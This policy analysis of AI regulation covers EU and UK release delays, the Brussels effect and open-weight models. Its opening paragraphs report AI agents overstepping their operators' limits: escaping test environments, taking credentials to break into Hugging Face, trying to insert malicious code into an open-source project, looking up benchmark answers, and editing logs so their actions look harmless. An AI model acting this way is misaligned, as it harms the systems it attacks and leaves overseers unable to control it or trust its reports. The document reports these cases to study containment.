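The third danger is that an AI system does something its operators did not want and would have stopped. In the summer of 2026 the most striking examples came from closed models. The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July was a set of OpenAI's models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, OpenAI was testing them with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed was sealed off. The models obtained credentials, found an unknown vulnerability and reached Hugging Face's live systems. The American closed models were out of control in this case, and Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to analyse the attack as part of its defence.

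AISI had a similar experience in its own tests. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 cases of "unsanctioned action" by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, some of them directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source software project. According to the accountancy body ICAEW, a project maintainer caught it, and after someone raised the alarm, agents also edited records of their actions to make them look harmless.

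AISI gave two reasons not to expect this behaviour in daily use. It had switched off the safeguards that the public versions have, and it had not restricted the agents' internet access, which organisations should do. Open models behave this way too. In August, K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, as Constantin notes, and Moonshot warns in its release notes that K3 may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous. These incidents came from different tests, so they can't show whether open or closed models misbehave more often.

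Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much of this risk comes from how people contain and deploy models, and that any organisation can practise containment on its own infrastructure. The most important controls on an agent are those of the company running it, which needs to decide what the agent can reach, record what it does, and be able to stop it. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) made the related point that Washington and Beijing spent the week of the Hugging Face news arguing about whose models people should use, but the most important news was about what a model had done.

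By this standard, a locally run open-weight model has advantages, since its operator holds all of these controls and no foreign government can cut off access to it. Outsiders can also examine the model without the developer's permission, as CAISI (2026) did when it assessed the abilities, security and safeguards of GLM-5.2. Independent auditors have begun to do the same.

One such audit also shows how hard it is to make a single judgment about an open model. Agarwal (2026), of Anzen Research, tested K3 on Moonshot's service with the company's filter on, then tested the official weights on another company's machines with no filter. The results differed enough that he warned against using single scores to make policy. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the filter, because K3 also reasoned before answering in the first setting but not in the second. Still, a government that tests an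 open model on one host has not tested what people will get from another.

A disadvantage of local copies is that when someone finds a fault, the developer can publish a better version but can't replace the old copies. A large bank with its own specialists may learn of the fault and replace its copy within days, but a small clinic that installed the model a year ago, through a contractor who has since left, might never hear about it.

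## Cases in which companies delayed products or changed them to comply

Some restrictions do not push users to alternatives, because the company delays its product or changes it to comply. Most of the AI examples come from the EU, which usually sets conditions on sale rather than banning products outright. If these rules pushed users to alternatives as much as some bans do, Europeans should have switched to other models in large numbers whenever a company held one back.

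### Delayed releases in the EU and the UK

The most systematic evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published in June 2026. It covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers checked whether each model reached the EU and the UK later than the United States, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

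The four companies delayed or withheld 11% of the 375 models in the EU and 7% in the UK, or about 41 and 26 models. The dataset contains 68 such cases, so it seems to count a model twice if it was delayed or withheld in both places. Meta had the highest rates, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

GovAI "tentatively" attributes 56 of the 68 cases primarily, though not necessarily solely, to regulation. It attributes nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or a product that was not ready, and three have neither label. GovAI is judging companies' motives from the outside. A company that delays a launch for commercial reasons can publicly blame the law, and GovAI might then record the delay as regulatory. CEPA reports that many European policymakers suspect American companies of slowing their launches to make a political point, while the companies say they are being prudent.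 Still, regulation would be the primary cause of most cases unless at least 22 of the 56 attributions were wrong.

Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially when companies wanted to train models on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced greater barriers than text models, probably because faces and voices easily identify people.

The UK kept the EU's data protection law almost unchanged when it left, yet it had fewer product delays. Market size doesn't explain this, since companies have more to gain from launching in the EU. GovAI attributes the difference to EU regulators enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to clarify how it applied to language models. Meta's experience supports this explanation. The economist Judith Arnal writes in *AI at Risk in the EU* that the UK quickly decided Meta could train a model on its users'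 data, while national authorities in the EU interpret the same law in contradictory ways.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had delayed any model. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025, ten months before GovAI's data end, and the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. The finding therefore covers a period when developers could have ignored these duties without a fine. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million. Figueiredo (2026), a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, notes that the researchers warned that enforcement could create barriers later.

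Delays had become rarer by 2026. In the first five months of that year, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK, perhaps because regulators had clarified the rules and the companies had become better at complying. The companies released some models, including Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Cyber, only to selected organisations. After the American order of June 2026, GovAI suggested that US national security policy might now limit European access more than European regulation does.

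### What Europeans did while they waited

GovAI counted releases but did not track users. Nobody seems to have measured what Europeans did while they waited for delayed products, so the lack of evidence that they switched to less controllable alternatives may only mean that nobody has looked for it.

Claude 3 Opus ranked as the most capable model available when Anthropic released it in March 2024. People in the UK could use it on Anthropic's chat website immediately, but people in the EU had to wait 71 days. The delay was a good opportunity to compare the use of rival chatbots in France and Britain, though the comparison would have missed some demand because developers in the EU could use the model through its API from the first day. Anyone who gave up waiting could also use ChatGPT, another hosted service.

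Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek had a small share of the European market in late 2025. This is modest evidence against a large shift to Chinese chatbots, though the estimate does not cover copies of open models that people run privately. A delay should also move less use to alternatives than a withdrawal would, because people have not yet built habits or software around the missing model. These cases are therefore weak evidence about what Europeans would do if a regulator cut off a model they already relied on.

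### Products held back from one region

Some companies withhold one product from a region while still selling others there. In June 2026 Apple announced Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant, and said that year's iPhone and iPad software would launch in the EU without it. According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), EU users would still get it on Macs and the Vision Pro headset.

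Apple blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to give rivals access on equal terms. It said the Commission's reading of the Act would force it to give any assistant direct access to users' data without essential protections, and that the Commission had rejected its plan to launch gradually over 18 months. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered that nothing in the Act prevented the launch and that Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption (Chan 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, discussed the dispute with Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, on 30 June, but the launch was still blocked the next day (Stanciuc 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*).

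Europeans without Siri AI can install another company's assistant on the same iPhone. Most of these assistants run on their providers' servers, so switching barely changes how far anyone can supervise them. Regnier complained that Apple's plan would have denied rival assistants an equal chance, so the Commission wants some substitution. GovAI's dataset would miss this case because Apple is not one of its four companies and Siri AI is a product built on Google's model, not a model itself. The dataset therefore probably understates the effect of the Digital Markets Act.

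In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its open-weight "multimodal" Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of unpredictable privacy regulation. It still planned to offer a text-only version there and the multimodal models in the UK, according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*. Meta's licence barred European companies from using the withheld models. But this was much harder to enforce than it would have been for a closed model, because people could copy the files into the EU once Meta had published them elsewhere. Fraudsters could ignore the licence, so the exclusion mostly affected careful users such as banks, who were the least likely to cause harm.

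### The Brussels effect

Some companies instead apply one jurisdiction's rules to all their customers. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this phenomenon in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). A company must follow EU rules to sell to Europeans, and often finds it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to maintain two versions. Foreign governments may then copy the rules, sometimes because local companies that already comply lobby for them. In a 2021 interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford said that "regulatory power is one of the few areas where unilateralism still works."

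Suppose, as an invented example, that complying with an EU rule costs a developer $50 million a year, and that selling the compliant version everywhere loses another $30 million in profit from customers elsewhere who preferred the old one. If keeping a separate European version costs $100 million, the developer will sell one version worldwide, for a total cost of $80 million. If a separate version costs only $10 million, it will sell two versions, for a total cost of $60 million. In either case, it will withdraw from the EU if it earns less there than the cheaper option costs, as it would if it earned only $40 million a year.

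Siegmann and Anderljung argue in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that a second version of a product costs more the earlier in production the two versions diverge, or "fork". Under a rule about training data, a developer that wants two versions may have to train a second model, and the cost of this early fork favours a single product. A company can meet some other rules by switching off a feature, which forks the product late and costs little.

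Anthropic's response to the June 2026 order is the clearest AI case of a company applying one government's rule worldwide. The order covered only foreigners, but the company took the models down for Americans too, as the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) noted. Fable 5 later returned with stricter safeguards for users in every country.

Evidence that AI companies follow European rules worldwide is thinner. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that the companies' privacy policies still use terms from the EU's data protection law. This doesn't prove that they treat other people's data as they treat Europeans', because a company can easily copy wording from one policy to another. The AI Act had left "only faint traces", and only the French developer Mistral mentioned it explicitly, in a supplementary document. Few governments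 have copied the Act either. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that Peru's laws were the closest to it and that only Canada and Brazil had similar drafts.

### Bradford's conditions applied to AI models

Bradford considers five conditions necessary for the Brussels effect. A jurisdiction needs a large market, capable regulators and the political will to write strict rules. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away, and producers must find it impractical or too costly to make different versions for different markets.

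Hosted models mostly meet the market condition, because their developers charge European customers and would lose that income by leaving. Developers that give their weights away earn little or nothing directly from European downloads, so they have less to lose. Meta's high rate of delays fits this pattern, but Meta also conflicts with data protection law more often because it trains on Facebook and Instagram posts. Smaller markets have less power over either kind of developer. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) warns that companies might leave the UK rather than accept rules they don't already follow elsewhere.

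The Commission now has the legal powers that the second condition requires. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the AI Act may also cover models that a company never releases publicly. Enforcement is much harder against a foreign developer of open-weight models that has no staff or sales in Europe. The Commission could press websites to remove the model files, but it could not recall copies that people have already downloaded.

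Political will is less certain. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that the European Parliament is considering the Digital Omnibus, a package that would make data rules easier for AI developers to work with. The EU is also reviewing its copyright rules, which could make access to the newest models harder. Relaxing a rule can shorten delays, but it also leaves companies with fewer compliance changes to extend to other countries.

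Bradford's fourth condition depends on consumers staying where they are. Investors can move their money when a country tightens its financial rules, but consumers rarely emigrate over a product, so companies must follow the rules where consumers live. VPNs weaken this condition for hosted models, and open-weight models weaken it much more because users can download them even if the seller stays out of their country. Regulators can still control what European hospitals, banks and cloud companies do with a downloaded model, because those organisations can't move out of their reach.

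Open-weight models fit the condition on separate versions better than hosted ones, but they fit the conditions on market size and reach much worse. A company can easily give each country a different version of a hosted model by adding a filter or switching off a feature, so one country's rule about a model's behaviour may not spread to others. Published weights are the same for everyone who downloads them. When Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the change reached users in every country. A government that persuaded the main open-weight developers to filter their training data could therefore affect use far beyond its borders, although skilled users could still retrain their copies.

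### Four possible outcomes between countries

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game between governments and companies. In each country, the government first decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government enforces the rule more strictly or tolerates the evasion, and companies can leave the market if the cost becomes too high. When many countries and companies play at once, there are four possible outcomes, one of which is the Brussels effect. The last column of the table adds what each outcome would mean for displaced use.

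| Outcome | When it is likely | Effect on displaced use |
|---|---|---|
| Separate national regimes | Complying is cheap, and companies gain little from a single worldwide product | Little displacement, with some evasion |
| Harmonization | Differences between rules cost companies and governments too much, and security matters less | Fewer unregulated places to go |
| Unilateral imposition (the Brussels effect) | One large market acts early and strictly, separate versions are expensive, and other governments don't push back | Little, because the product sold abroad follows the same rule |
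| Fragmentation | Governments treat AI as a matter of security or national identity and accept the cost | The most, because companies make separate products or leave |

Lancieri and colleagues use merger control as an example of harmonization. One country can block a worldwide merger, so governments and companies both had reason to align merger review rules. A government can stop a worldwide AI release only if it has authority over the developer, as Washington had over Anthropic. Most countries lack that authority, so they have less to offer in exchange for common rules.

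In 2025 they expected fragmentation, with selective cooperation between allies, and thought a Brussels effect unlikely in the short to medium term. Their main evidence was an American executive order of January 2025 that rescinded safety requirements, which they saw as a move towards light rules that suited industry. The June 2026 order was inconsistent with that move because it hurt one of the leading American developers, though it matched their broader reasoning that governments accept such harm when they see AI as a security matter.

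Harmonization faces resistance within the United States too, where the federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate the most advanced models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Rules might also converge less formally. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, contrasts the Brussels effect with "experimentalist governance", in which the AI Act is one approach among several and governments cooperate and learn from one another. Separate national regimes might then develop into common rules, but this process is slow, while an open-weight model can spread worldwide in a day.

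### Rules that hold and rules that leak

A large market helps regulators obtain compliance only while companies want to stay in it. The EU can make a developer of hosted models delay or change its product, but a small country that makes the same demand may lose the product, as in the $40 million example. Market size gives regulators even less power over suppliers that earn nothing in the market.

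Users can get around a rule if even one supplier refuses to comply, so the number of suppliers matters. Suppose each supplier of an adequate substitute has a 90% chance of complying, independently of the others. The chance that all of them comply is 66% with four suppliers (0.9⁴) but only 19% with 16. For the most advanced closed models, regulators deal with a handful of companies. Once developers publish the weights of models of similar quality, every host that runs them is another possible supplier.

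If companies accept them, conditions on a product drive fewer users to less controllable alternatives than bans do, because users can keep the supervised product. ChatGPT's return to Italy and Fable 5's return both followed this pattern, and rules that license cryptocurrency exchanges caused almost no detectable departure of traders. A condition can still become a ban if a company finds it too costly or refuses it for tactical reasons, as happened with Siri AI, which is absent from European iPhones. Governments can reduce that risk by stating early what would count as compliance. The slow clarification of data protection law increased it, and companies delayed models that regulators might eventually have allowed.

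Joint restrictions work best when they include the country that makes the substitute. Similarly, China's participation sharply reduced the estimate of carbon leakage from EU rules. If the United States, the EU and the UK all adopted the same rule on AI models, their users could no longer avoid it by switching between Western hosted models, but they could still use Chinese open-weight models. In the journal article *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri and colleagues expect countries with similar interests to form clubs around common rules. A club without China could still restrict the newest closed models for the few months until open ones caught up.
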